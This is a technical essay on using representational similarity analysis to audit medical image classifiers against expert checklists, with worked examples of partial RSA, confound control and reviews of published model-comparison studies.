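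The critics themselves offer a more practical defence, which is that RSA works well when the researcher builds the reference from an explicit hypothesis, and that problems arise when the reference comes from a complex system processing rich images. An expert checklist is an explicit hypothesis because, unlike with direct similarity judgments or text embeddings, the auditor knows exactly which attributes put two lesions 1/3 apart. The checklist still doesn't reveal what produced the model's distances, but the auditor can build and test further RDMs for rival explanations, such as the camera.

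### Partial RSA

In the four-lesion example that gave a score of 0.93, suppose that A and B come from clinic 1 and C and D from clinic 2. The clinic RDM has a distance of 0 for AB and CD and 1 for the other four pairs, which become ranks of 1.5 and 4.5. The clinic RDM's rank correlation is 0.83 with the model's RDM and 0.89 with the expert's. A model that recognised only the clinic would therefore score 0.89 against the expert, barely less than the actual model's 0.93.

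Partial RSA measures the agreement that remains after controlling for the confound. The auditor predicts both the model's ranks and the expert's from the clinic's, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what is left over. To derive the formula, rescale each set of ranks to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and call them m for the model, e for the expert and c for the clinic. The best linear prediction of m from c is r(mc) × c, where r(mc) is the correlation between them. The leftovers are

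m − r(mc) × c and e − r(ec) × c

Multiplying these together and averaging over the pairs gives r(me) − 2 × r(mc) × r(ec) + r(mc) × r(ec), which simplifies to r(me) − r(mc) × r(ec). The variances of the leftovers are 1 − r(mc)² and 1 − r(ec)². Dividing by the square root of their product turns the average into a correlation:

partial RSA = (r(me) − r(mc) × r(ec)) / √((1 − r(mc)²) × (1 − r(ec)²))

For the four lesions this is

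(0.926 − 0.828 × 0.894) / √((1 − 0.686) × (1 − 0.800)) = 0.74

Most of the agreement appears to remain, but examining the individual pairs leads to a different conclusion. Because the clinic RDM has only two values, each residual is a pair's rank minus the average rank of its group, which is 1.5 for pairs within a clinic and 4.5 for pairs from different clinics.

| Pair | Clinics | Model's rank | Model's leftover | Expert's rank | Expert's leftover | Product |
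|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | Same | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | Same | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| AC | Different | 3 | −1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| AD | Different | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| BC | Different | 6 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| BD | Different | 4 | −0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The products add up to 3, of which AC contributes 2.25, but the whole score depends on AC. The expert put A and C slightly closer together than the other pairs from different clinics because both lesions have a veil. If the expert had given them a distance of 1 like the others, the expert's ranks would be identical to the clinic's, and there would be nothing left to correlate. The partial score of 0.74 therefore means only that the model also put A and C closer together than the other pairs from different clinics. Swapping the model's distances for AC and BC would lower the ordinary score from 0.93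 to 0.56 and the partial score from 0.74 to −0.74.

A permutation test that shuffles lesions only within their clinics shows how weak this is. Only the original of the four possible arrangements reaches 0.74, so the p-value is 0.25. Real audits have thousands of pairs, but when concept and confound are strongly linked, the partial score can still depend on a few images, like the ten that went against the pattern earlier. The auditor should remove images one at a time and check how much the partial score changes.

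Partial RSA also removes only as much of the confound as the confound's RDM captures. Suppose a model distinguishes images only by camera and scores 0.64 against the expert, as in the 90% case above. The auditor has no record of the camera, so they estimate its effect from image colour, and the resulting RDM correlates at 0.80 with the true camera RDM. If the errors in this estimate are unrelated to diagnosis, the partial score will be about 0.45, even though the model represents nothing about lesions. With the true camera RDM, no agreement would remain.

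Controlling for the clinic can also hide a concept that the model represents. If clinic 1 really sees more lesions with streaks, streaks and clinic share some of their variation, and the formula attributes all of it to the clinic. A low partial score therefore doesn't show that the model fails to represent streaks, because these images may not be enough to separate the effect of streaks from that of the clinic.

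### A well-designed example from text

*Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (Zhu, Duan and Li, 2026) is a good example of controlling for confounds in an expert comparison, though it uses text rather than images. It compares language-model embeddings with symptoms of mental illness, using posts from 28 Reddit communities. Seventeen covered mental health topics such as depression and social anxiety, and 11 were controls on subjects such as fitness, jokes and personal finance.

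To build the expert reference, two annotators independently marked whether each community had each of 14 symptoms. One had a background in clinical psychology and the other in computational linguistics. They agreed on 94.1% of the 392 entries, and a third person settled the rest. The study averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and correlated the distances between these averages with the Jaccard distances between symptom profiles.

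The control communities have no symptoms by definition, which creates a strong confound. Every mental-health community is at a distance of 1 from every control, whatever its symptoms. Those 187 pairs and the 55 pairs of controls make up 242 of the 378 pairs, so symptoms can distinguish only the remaining 136. A simple RDM recording whether two communities are both mental-health or both controls correlated with the expert RDM at 0.71. A model could therefore score well just by separating posts about mental illness from control posts, such as those about gym routines.

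Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by reporting three scores. One used all 28 communities, one used only the 17 on mental health, and one used all 28 but controlled for the split between those 17 and the rest. They tested two embedding models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, before and after training each to recognise which community a post came from.

| Analysis | Smaller model, before training | Smaller model, after | Larger model, before | Larger model, after |
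|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 communities | 0.703 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.789 |
| 17 mental-health communities | 0.541 | 0.712 | 0.628 | 0.763 |
| All 28, controlling for the split | 0.567 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.682 |

The paper treats the restricted analysis as the main result, which seems right. The split doesn't vary among the 17 mental-health communities, so it can't contribute to the score, and no statistical adjustment is needed. The full set also nearly hides the effect of training, which raised the smaller model's score by 0.171 among the mental-health communities but by only 0.055 over all 28.

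The study then controlled for four other confounds, one at a time. The table gives the range over the four versions of the model.

| Confound | Correlation with the model | Agreement with the expert after controlling for it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone of the words | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Writing style, such as sentence length | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Share of emotional and social words | 0.41 to 0.46 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
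| Topics discussed | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.49 |

Controlling for emotional tone has almost no effect on the agreement, so a study that controlled only for tone would have made the agreement look more robust than it is. Controlling for topic reduces it much more. But insomnia, for example, is both a topic of posts and a symptom, so some of what this control removes is probably the structure the study was looking for.

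These partial scores appear to be based on all 28 communities, so the difference between mental-health and control communities could still account for part of what remains. Controlling for topics among the 17 mental-health communities alone would have been a harder test, as would controlling for all four confounds together. The confidence intervals come from resampling posts, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with different communities.

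An image audit could copy the design by restricting the comparison to images from a single clinic, or to pairs from the same clinic, and using confound RDMs for camera, ink, skin tone and the lesion's position on the body. Restriction reduces the data. With 50 images from each of two clinics, keeping only same-clinic pairs leaves 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs. In the four-lesion example, only AB and CD would remain, and no score can be computed because the expert gives them the same distance.

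### Making the concept and the confound vary independently

With partial RSA, the auditor tries to separate the concept from the confound after collecting the images. It's better to choose a set of images in which the two are uncorrelated. For a binary concept and two clinics, the auditor would use equal numbers of all four combinations, here 25 melanomas and 25 moles from each clinic. The camera model in the first table would then score −0.01, leaving almost nothing to correct statistically.

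Balancing a lopsided archive can mean discarding most of its images. An archive of 100 images in which 90% follow the pattern has only five melanomas from clinic 2 and five moles from clinic 1, so a balanced subset has just 20 images and 190 pairs. With 1,000 images and the same pattern, the balanced subset has 200. Collecting more images of the rare combinations is therefore more useful than adding any number of the common ones. Dujmović and colleagues similarly recommend using "controversial stimuli", images chosen because rival models make different predictions about them. In this archive, those would include melanomas photographed at clinic 2, where most images are of moles.

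With several concepts and confounds, the auditor usually can't find images for every combination, but can still check how strongly the hypothesis RDMs correlate with each other. In *MEG Evidence That Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations Encode Visual but Not Lexical Representations*, Dirani and Pylkkänen (2023) studied brain activity while people saw 16 things as pictures and as words. They matched the animate and inanimate words on properties such as length and frequency. They also built separate RDMs for meaning, appearance, sound and word frequency, and confirmed that no two hypothesis RDMs correlated at 0.3 or more.

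That limit would be too high for many audits. If a confound's RDM correlates with the expert's at 0.29, a model that follows only the confound will score 0.29, which could be as high as the scores the auditor wants to interpret. A low correlation also doesn't guarantee that two hypotheses are distinct. Dirani and Pylkkänen note that features of meaning such as "has wings" may contain visual information. Similarly, "blue-whitish veil" is partly a description of colour, so no choice of images could completely separate it from colour.

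Before asking specialists for their time, the auditor can test the design by simulation. One method, called model recovery, is to generate artificial data from each candidate model and check whether the analysis identifies the right one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that even with millions of simulated judgments about triplets, the analysis identified the correct model less than 80% of the time. For an audit, the candidates could be imaginary models that follow only the checklist, only the camera or only the ink, with some random variation. If the analysis can't tell these apart using the planned images, it won't show what a real model has learned.

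When the archive has too few of the rare combinations, the auditor can create them by editing images. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, argue that researchers will need to manipulate images experimentally to remove such confounds. The pen-mark study shows how this could work, since it photographed the same lesions with and without ink. If every lesion appears in both versions, ink can't be linked to diagnosis in the test set. An auditor could also adjust the colours of each photograph to imitate the other clinic's camera, then compute the distances among all the versions. (Editing images to see whether the model's output changes is a different test, with a different purpose.)

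Software that changes the colour of a photograph may also blur the edge of the lesion or leave traces that the model picks up. Rahman and colleagues' image generator had similar side effects. Physical changes, such as drawing on the skin, are safer, but few confounds can be changed this way. For example, a lesion can't be moved to another patient.

### Confounds that nobody has listed

All these methods require the auditor to name the confound first. Partial RSA needs an RDM for it, and balancing needs a record of which images have it. An auditor can easily miss a confound like the surrounding skin texture in DeGrave and colleagues' study. Dujmović and colleagues say they know of no statistical method that can completely eliminate confounds when the images are complex and the confounds unknown. Testing on held-out images doesn't help if the same confound runs through the whole dataset.

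Controlling for a broad label such as the clinic also controls for lighting, patient age and anything else that differs between clinics, including differences nobody has thought of. It does not control for confounds that vary within a clinic, such as ink that a surgeon puts on only the most worrying lesions.

A detailed reference also helps, because a confound must then reproduce a whole pattern of distances to score well. In the VGG-16 study, a pixel whose position identified the category perfectly still produced a low score when the distances between its positions didn't match the target's. If the reference is a single binary attribute, any property that correlates strongly with it will produce a high score. A graded checklist with many attributes is harder to match by accident, though the study based on the category tree shows that broad groupings can be enough for a match.

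Because of the modulation effect, auditors can also look for unknown confounds by repeating the audit on images from other hospitals. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on a wider variety of datasets for this reason. If the score falls sharply at a hospital with different cameras and patients, something specific to the first images may have raised the original score, though the new images could also be harder or contain fewer of the relevant lesions. A stable score makes a confound specific to one hospital less likely, but it doesn't exclude confounds that arise from medical practice itself, since surgeons at the new hospital may also mark the lesions that worry them.

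## What comparisons with experts and among models have found

Researchers compare a vision model's representational distances with those from specialists, people with no special training, or other models. Only comparisons with specialists give direct evidence about whether the model has learned their concepts, and that evidence is limited and mostly negative. The other comparisons use far more data, but they mainly show auditors how much a single similarity score can obscure.

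### Comparisons with specialists

In the most direct test, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues asked two radiologists which of two chest X-rays was more similar to a reference X-ray. One radiologist judged 300 of these triplets, and the second judged 100 of them. They agreed on 73 of those 100. If both were equally reliable and made independent errors, a model that perfectly captured their shared judgment would match either of them about 84% of the time. The 18 public models matched the first radiologist between 43% and 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

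With 300 triplets, a model had to match roughly 56% of the choices to stand clearly above chance, so the test could have missed weak agreement. It's hard to see how it could have missed strong agreement. In 77 of the triplets, only one candidate shared a finding with the reference, such as fluid around the lungs. These should have been easier, but the models matched the radiologist on 39% to 56% of them, and again none was significantly above chance. (The findings came from the datasets' own labels, which agreed with the same radiologist on only 74% of the 480 X-rays she or he checked, so some of these triplets may not have been easier at all.)

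Linear probes for 14 findings had an average AUC between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the model. Much as with colours in V1, the findings could be decoded from the embeddings, but the distances between embeddings did not follow the radiologists' sense of similarity.

The same researchers also used taxonomies as references. They averaged the embeddings of the X-rays with each finding and compared the distances between these averages with distances in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. For the 18 models together, the correlation was 0.085, against 0.055 for a chance baseline, and the difference was not significant. The models' distances correlated much more strongly with how often findings occurred together in the same patients (0.713, against a baseline of 0.175). The models seem to place findings close together when patients often have both. That is useful medical information,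 but a radiologist would not classify two findings as the same kind of thing for that reason.

For skin lesions, no model's distances between diagnoses correlated significantly with the cell type that the lesions arise from, or with whether they are malignant. An auditor might use a diagnostic tree like this because it is easy to build. The result is weak evidence against the models, because a handful of diagnoses gives very few pairs to compare. It may also reflect the tree as much as the models, since related lesions needn't look alike.

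Earlier work on skin lesions used a different set of expert features, the ABCD rule, which covers asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation and diameter. A 2021 pilot study used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin images, to compare several networks with a conventional classifier that used only these four features. The networks and the conventional classifier tended to be right and wrong on the same images, and the researchers took this as a sign that both relied on related features.

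That inference is weak, because any two fairly accurate classifiers will often be right together. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%. The researchers also measured how well the regions a network attended to overlapped with the lesion's outline. Good overlap shows that the network attended to the lesion, but not whether it used the border, the colour or something else within the outline. Software measured the ABCD features from automatic outlines, so no dermatologist judged the images for the comparison.

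Reimers (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, took a more careful statistical approach to the same rule, using tests that check whether two quantities are still related when a third is held fixed. An auditor could use such a test to check whether a classifier's output varies with border irregularity among lesions with the same diagnosis. If it does, the diagnosis alone can't explain the relationship, but the classifier could still be responding to some other property that accompanies irregular borders.

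*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025), a study of mammography, involved radiologists more closely. Two of them helped compile a list of 763 concepts, about half from breast imaging and the rest ordinary words for colours, materials, objects and things in nature. The researchers then used Mammo-CLIP, a model trained to match mammograms with text, to score how well each test image fitted each concept. They labelled individual neurons, the single numbers in a layer's output, with the concept whose scores most closely followed the neuron's activity across the images.

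Networks trained on mammograms had more neurons with clinically relevant labels than networks trained on other images. Further training for a specific task strengthened some groups of concepts, such as benign calcifications, and weakened others, such as those related to breast density. An overall count of clinical concepts could easily hide this trade-off, because a gain in one group can offset a loss in another.

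However, although the radiologists chose the words, Mammo-CLIP matched them to images. Its image encoder was also one of the networks examined, so the model supplying the labels and the model being labelled were trained on the same data. Part of the advantage of mammography training may come from this overlap. When other researchers applied the method to a breast cancer classifier trained on images alone, they found lower alignment with the clinical concepts than for Mammo-CLIP and more labels unrelated to mammography. This result would be expected whether or not the overlap contributed to Mammo-CLIP's advantage.

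Of these studies, only those using the radiologists' triplets and the disease classifications tested a model's distances against a standard set by specialists. Neither comparison supports the idea that current medical models arrange images as specialists do. But the triplets come mainly from one radiologist's judgments of one type of image, and an audit built around a detailed checklist might produce a different result.

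### Comparisons among medical models

Comparing models with each other takes much less work because it requires only images. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Mishra and Lotter (2025) applied RSA to six pathology models and one network trained on everyday images. They took 50,000 small patches from 1,000 tissue slides covering four types of cancer and divided them into five batches of 10,000. For each batch, they built each model's RDM from Euclidean distances and compared the RDMs using Spearman's correlation.

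Models trained with the same general method weren't always similar. UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, which both learned from images alone using the same general method, had the highest similarity score of any two models, 0.555. Virchow2 also learned that way, but the pathology model it resembled least was UNI2. Training on text as well as images didn't reliably make models more alike either.

Mishra and Lotter's next analysis suggests that the two models' agreement of 0.555 may have a less flattering explanation than that they discovered the same facts about tissue. They used Cliff's delta to compare distances between patches from the same slide with distances between patches from different slides. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen between-slide distance is larger than a randomly chosen within-slide distance, minus the probability that it is smaller. It is 0 if the slide makes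 no difference and 1 if every within-slide distance is smaller than every between-slide distance. They did the same for patches from the same or different types of cancer, leaving out pairs from a single slide.

They then repeated the analysis after stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each patch to a common standard. Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, so this should remove some of the colour differences that identify a slide, without changing the tissue.

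| Model | Slide, original | Slide, normalised | Cancer type, original | Cancer type, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2 | 0.751 | 0.692 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| Virchow2 | 0.615 | 0.547 | 0.120 | 0.084 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.762 | 0.712 | 0.138 | 0.124 |
| CONCH | 0.596 | 0.563 | 0.135 | 0.112 |
| PLIP | 0.700 | 0.557 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| KEEP | 0.703 | 0.613 | 0.210 | 0.169 |
| Everyday images | 0.367 | 0.326 | 0.066 | 0.059 |

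A delta of 0.762 means that a between-slide distance is larger than a within-slide distance about 88% of the time. For cancer type, the corresponding figure is only about 60% even for the best model, where 50% would be chance. Some dependence on the slide is legitimate, since two patches from one slide come from the same patient and often from the same kind of tissue. But staining clearly contributes, because normalising it reduced the slide effect by amounts ranging from 5.5% for CONCH to 20.5% for PLIP.

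The effect of cancer type also fell, and proportionally more than the slide effect in all six pathology models, by between 10% and 39%. The distances had shown little about disease, and some of that may have reflected colour. Normalisation may also have removed colour differences that a pathologist would consider meaningful, and these figures can't separate the two possibilities.

None of this would have been visible from the RSA scores between models, because normalisation changed each pathology model's average score with the others by less than 0.02. Mishra and Lotter suggest that the strong slide effect may even explain why Prov-GigaPath resembled the other models most, with an average score of 0.523. If every model groups patches by slide, this shared response to a confound can produce agreement between them, and the model that groups by slide most strongly will look the most typical.

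The scores also depended on the choice of distance. With a correlation distance instead of a Euclidean one, UNI2's average score with the other pathology models rose from 0.421 to 0.527, moving it from second lowest to second highest. Virchow2 stayed lowest and Prov-GigaPath stayed highest. Mishra and Lotter describe their overall findings as robust to this change, which is fair for those two models but not for UNI2.

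Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. They measured the neighbour overlap between models and tested what explained its variation across X-rays. The hospital dataset an X-ray came from explained 48% of the variation on its own, and the direction of the beam relative to the patient explained 36%. The 14 medical findings explained 10%, but less than 1% once the researchers accounted for the dataset, the beam direction, and the patient's sex and age. In a separate set of X-rays, a linear probe identified the scanner's manufacturer with 86% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one.

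Agreement between models was low overall. Two public models shared an average of 0.9 of the ten nearest neighbours on chest X-rays and 3.0 on pathology images, with skin, eye and breast images in between. A network with random weights shared about 0.4 of the ten with the public models on chest X-rays.

### The effect of training on diagnoses

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained 101 models under controlled conditions to test whether training on diagnostic labels pulls models towards a common clinical representation. In the main experiment, they trained the models on the same 121,135 chest X-rays but with different objectives. For each objective, they trained three copies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the images. The table gives the agreement between copies for the smaller of two model sizes.

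| What the model learned to do | Neighbours shared by two copies, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Predict 13 medical findings from labels | 0.6 |
| Fill in hidden parts of an image | 4.1 |
| Match a slowly changing copy of itself | 5.7 |
| Recognise two altered versions of one image | 6.1 |
| Match an image with its written report | 6.5 |

Label training produced by far the least consistent models, although they were the second most accurate at detecting findings. The result held for larger models and for a second way of training on chest X-rays. On pathology images, the smaller label-trained models were also clearly the least consistent, with 2.7 shared neighbours compared with 4.5 or more for the other methods. Among the larger models, the consistency of label training was barely distinguishable from that of one other method.

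A likely explanation is that labels constrain an embedding very little. To predict 13 findings, a network needs 13 directions that each separate X-rays with a finding from those without it, and training doesn't determine how it arranges images that have the same findings. Filling in hidden parts of an image or matching it with a detailed report constrains the embedding more, so the copies can differ less.

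Models can also contain the same information while arranging images differently. Using 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, the researchers fitted a linear mapping from one public model's embeddings to another's. A probe trained on the second model kept 98.7% of its original AUC, on average, when applied to the first model's converted embeddings. Yet the same models shared fewer than one neighbour in ten.

An audit result for one copy of a diagnostic classifier may therefore not hold for the next version, even if the developer retrains it on the same images. These figures come from neighbour overlap, and an RSA score that uses all the distances could be more stable. The auditor can test this by scoring several copies. If the developer can supply just one, the result applies only to that copy.

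### Comparisons with ordinary people

Studies of everyday objects draw on far more human judgments than medical studies do. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices about images of 1,854 objects with choices derived from VGG-16's embeddings. For any three images, the network's choice was the image outside the pair with the most similar embeddings.

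The researchers derived a small number of dimensions that best predicted each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. Each object scores zero or higher on every dimension, and most of its scores are close to zero, which tends to make the dimensions easy to name. The similarities computed from the two sets of dimensions correlated at 0.55.

A moderate score like this could mean that the network had a blurred version of the human dimensions, or that it had some of them and lacked others. Two raters sorted the dimensions into types without knowing which came from humans and which from the network. The human dimensions were mostly about what an object is or is for, such as food or animals. The network had many more that were about appearance, such as being round or green, or that mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which was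 trained on text as well as images.

Even dimensions that looked the same in people and the network differed. The best-matched pairs correlated at up to 0.80, and the images that scored highest on both usually seemed to show the same thing. To find the differences, the researchers looked for images that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. On a dimension that appeared to represent animals, the network gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and wire mesh. An auditor who checked only the top images would have labelled this dimension "animal" and missed the difference.

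It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of what all of them explained about human similarity, so the overall score did not depend on a few good matches. However, in a sizable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same object because of different dimensions.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, did a similar analysis for 360 photographs of rocks. The 30 categories came from geologists' classifications, but ordinary participants rated the similarities, so this is also a comparison with lay perception. The models included image networks and vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. For the image networks, the researchers calculated similarity from distances between embeddings. They showed the vision-language models each of the 64,620 pairs of photographs and asked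 for a similarity rating from 1 to 9.

They then used multidimensional scaling, which places items in a space with few dimensions so that the distances between them match their similarities as closely as possible. They placed the rocks in eight dimensions for each model, then rotated and stretched the result to fit the eight human dimensions. The table gives the correlation on each dimension for four of the models.

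| Human dimension | ResNet-50 | CLIP | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Grain size | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Roughness | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Organisation | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Strength of colour | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Red or green hue | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
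| Possibly shape | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Newer models have since replaced these, so their ranking matters less than the pattern. GPT-4o and Qwen have almost the same average, but Qwen follows hue far better. CLIP averages 0.65 even though its space contains almost nothing corresponding to hue. A skin model could similarly match dermatologists' judgments of size and texture but fail to distinguish blue lesions from brown ones.

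A low value on one dimension can also be an artefact of the method. When the researchers allowed ten dimensions instead of eight for GPT-4o, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. The ratings contained the hue information, but reducing them to eight dimensions had removed most of it. An auditor who reduces embeddings before looking for concepts should therefore check whether a missing concept appears when more dimensions are kept.

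The researchers also used each space to predict how people learning to classify rocks would categorize them. The space from GPT-4o's ratings explained 89% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 84% for the space from human similarity ratings. The human space was noisy because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, and the gap almost disappeared when the researchers added five human-rated features to both spaces. This supports using a network to fill in sparse expert ratings, but only for kinds of similarity on which it is known to agree with people. No one has shown such agreement for the clinical similarity of X-rays, and the radiologists' triplets suggest otherwise.

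The consequences of a model's agreement with people also depend on which judgments they agree on. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people could understand the features of six vision transformers. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which break an embedding down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Participants saw example images that activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

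Models that agreed more closely with people about coarse similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, had features that people found easier to locate and describe. The correlation across models was about 0.85 on the main dataset. Agreement about fine similarities, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, showed no such relationship, and neither did image classification accuracy.

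With six models and many correlations tested, this result is suggestive at best. On a second dataset of coarse judgments, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. But the distinction matters for medicine, where difficult decisions often depend on fine differences. A model could score well by separating rashes from tumours, and have features that people can easily name, without distinguishing an early melanoma from an unusual mole as a dermatologist would.

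### Finding which concepts carry a score

Separate RDMs for each checklist item help show which concepts account for a score, but scoring the items one at a time can be misleading. In the four-lesion example, streaks alone score 0.83 but the blue-whitish veil alone scores exactly 0, which makes the model appear to ignore the veil.

That conclusion would be wrong. The two pairs that match on streaks, AB and CD, both differ on the veil, so the strong effect of streaks hides the weaker effect of the veil. It's better to fit all the concepts together:

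model's distance ≈ constant + b₁ × (streaks distance) + b₂ × (veil distance)

The best fit to the model's distances in the example has a constant of 0, b₁ = 0.55 and b₂ = 0.25, so differing on streaks adds 0.55 to the distance between two lesions and differing on the veil adds 0.25. Among the four pairs that differ on streaks, the lesions are closer together in the two pairs that match on the veil (0.5 and 0.6) than in the two that don't (0.7 and 0.9).

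The third attribute, regression structures, can't be added. In these four lesions it is present exactly when streaks are absent, so the two attributes have identical RDMs, and the 0.55 could belong to either or be shared. Concepts rarely overlap perfectly in a real test set, but strongly related ones still produce unstable weights. The auditor should resample the images to check how much the weights change, and include the RDMs of suspected confounds in the same fit.

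This method finds only concepts that someone has listed. Other methods start from the concepts in the models themselves. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona describe one, called RSVC, for comparing two models:

1. Take the images that the models assign to a class, such as blue jays, cut them into patches and record each model's embeddings of the patches.
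2. Break the first model's embeddings down into a small set of recurring patterns, so that each patch is approximately a weighted sum of them. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and its weight in a patch is its strength there.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts these strengths from the second model's embeddings of the same patches.
4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the real ones, giving a separate score for each concept.
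5. Repeat the process in the other direction.

In the researchers' illustration, both models represent the sky behind a blue jay, but the second represents the bird's tail poorly. A single similarity score would average across the two concepts, so a good match on the sky could offset a poor one on the tail.

RSVC also tests whether a mismatch between two models affects their output. For one concept at a time, the researchers replace the real strengths with those predicted from the other model, rebuild the first model's embeddings, pass them through its final layer and check whether the output changes. This test goes further than any comparison of distances and is close to an intervention on the concept.

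As with the "animal" dimension, the top images can be misleading. The regression prioritizes accuracy on the largest strengths, so two models may have the same top images for a concept but differ on all the others. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore display the patches where the prediction is much too high or much too low.

An auditor could adapt RSVC by replacing the second model with the expert's checklist. Predicting checklist items from the model's embeddings is ordinary probing, but the auditor could also extract the model's own concepts and try to predict their strengths from the dermatologist's entries. A concept that the checklist can't predict is one the model represents but the experts didn't list. The images where that concept is strong might show surgical ink, a ruler at the edge of the photograph, or a feature of the lesion that dermatologists respond to but have no name for.

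## Why agreement does not show that the model uses a concept

A high RSA score doesn't show that the model uses the concept, even if the auditor has ruled out every confound in the test images, and a counterexample with four images is enough to prove this. The score depends only on the embeddings, while the model's decision also depends on what the later layers do with them.

Suppose an expert's concept c, say a blue-whitish veil, and a shortcut s, say surgical ink, are each coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent. Image A has both, B has only the veil, C has only the ink and D has neither, so the veil and the ink are uncorrelated across the four images. Two models turn each image into the same embedding, (c, s). The first model's output layer has weights (1, 0) and outputs c, while the second's has weights (0, 1) and outputs s.

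The table gives the squared Euclidean distances for this embedding and two stretched versions of it, along with each set's Pearson correlation with the expert's distances.

| Pairs | What differs | Expert, by veil | Embedding (c, s) | Embedding (c, 3s) | Embedding (3c, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | Ink | 0 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| AC and BD | Veil | 1 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| AD and BC | Both | 1 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
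| RSA score | | | 0.50 | −0.41 | 0.99 |

The two models have identical RDMs, so both score 0.50. But adding a veil to an image would flip the first model's output and leave the second's unchanged.

Stretching one coordinate of the embedding makes the mismatch worse. A model with the embedding (c, 3s) that outputs c scores −0.41, although its output depends only on the veil. A model with the embedding (3c, s) that outputs s scores 0.99, although its output doesn't depend on the veil. So neither a high score nor a low one shows whether a model uses a concept.

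Partial RSA can't fix this, because each set of distances in the table is a weighted sum of the veil and ink distances. Controlling for ink therefore raises every score to exactly 1, even for the models that output s. Partial RSA separates the veil from the ink within the embeddings, but the models differ in their output layers.

Auditing the output instead would work in this example, because a model that outputs c would score 1 and a model that outputs s would score −0.5. It would help much less with a real melanoma classifier, whose output is a single number that combines every feature it uses.

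These models are artificial, and a trained network might be less likely to devote so much of its representation to information it doesn't use, or so little to information it relies on. But experiments show that at least the second happens easily in trained networks.

### Features that matter equally but don't look equal

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of the same input, a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries added up to an odd number, which no weighted sum of the entries can reveal. The two features were statistically independent, and each had its own output. After training, the networks reported both correctly on every held-out test input.

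Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*, a later article on what the experiments mean for neuroscience, that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the embeddings just before the output layer, and the hard feature for only about 5%. When the embeddings were plotted along their two main directions of variation, they formed two clusters that followed the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible in the plot.

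The networks nevertheless relied on both features. The researchers could reverse a network's answer about the hard feature for every test input by shifting its embeddings along that feature's direction. This left its answers about the easy feature unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. The easy feature's direction worked the same way but needed larger shifts.

A feature's share of the variance determines how much it contributes, on average, to the squared distance between two embeddings. The hard feature therefore contributed about a tenth as much as the easy one, which distorted RSA comparisons between networks. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar even to one another. Cosine distance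 gave much the same pattern as Euclidean distance.

A dermatologist's checklist also mixes features that are easy and hard to compute. A lesion's overall colour takes little computation, but a model has to combine many small lines to detect an atypical pigment network. The pigment network could score much lower than colour even in a model that relies on both equally.

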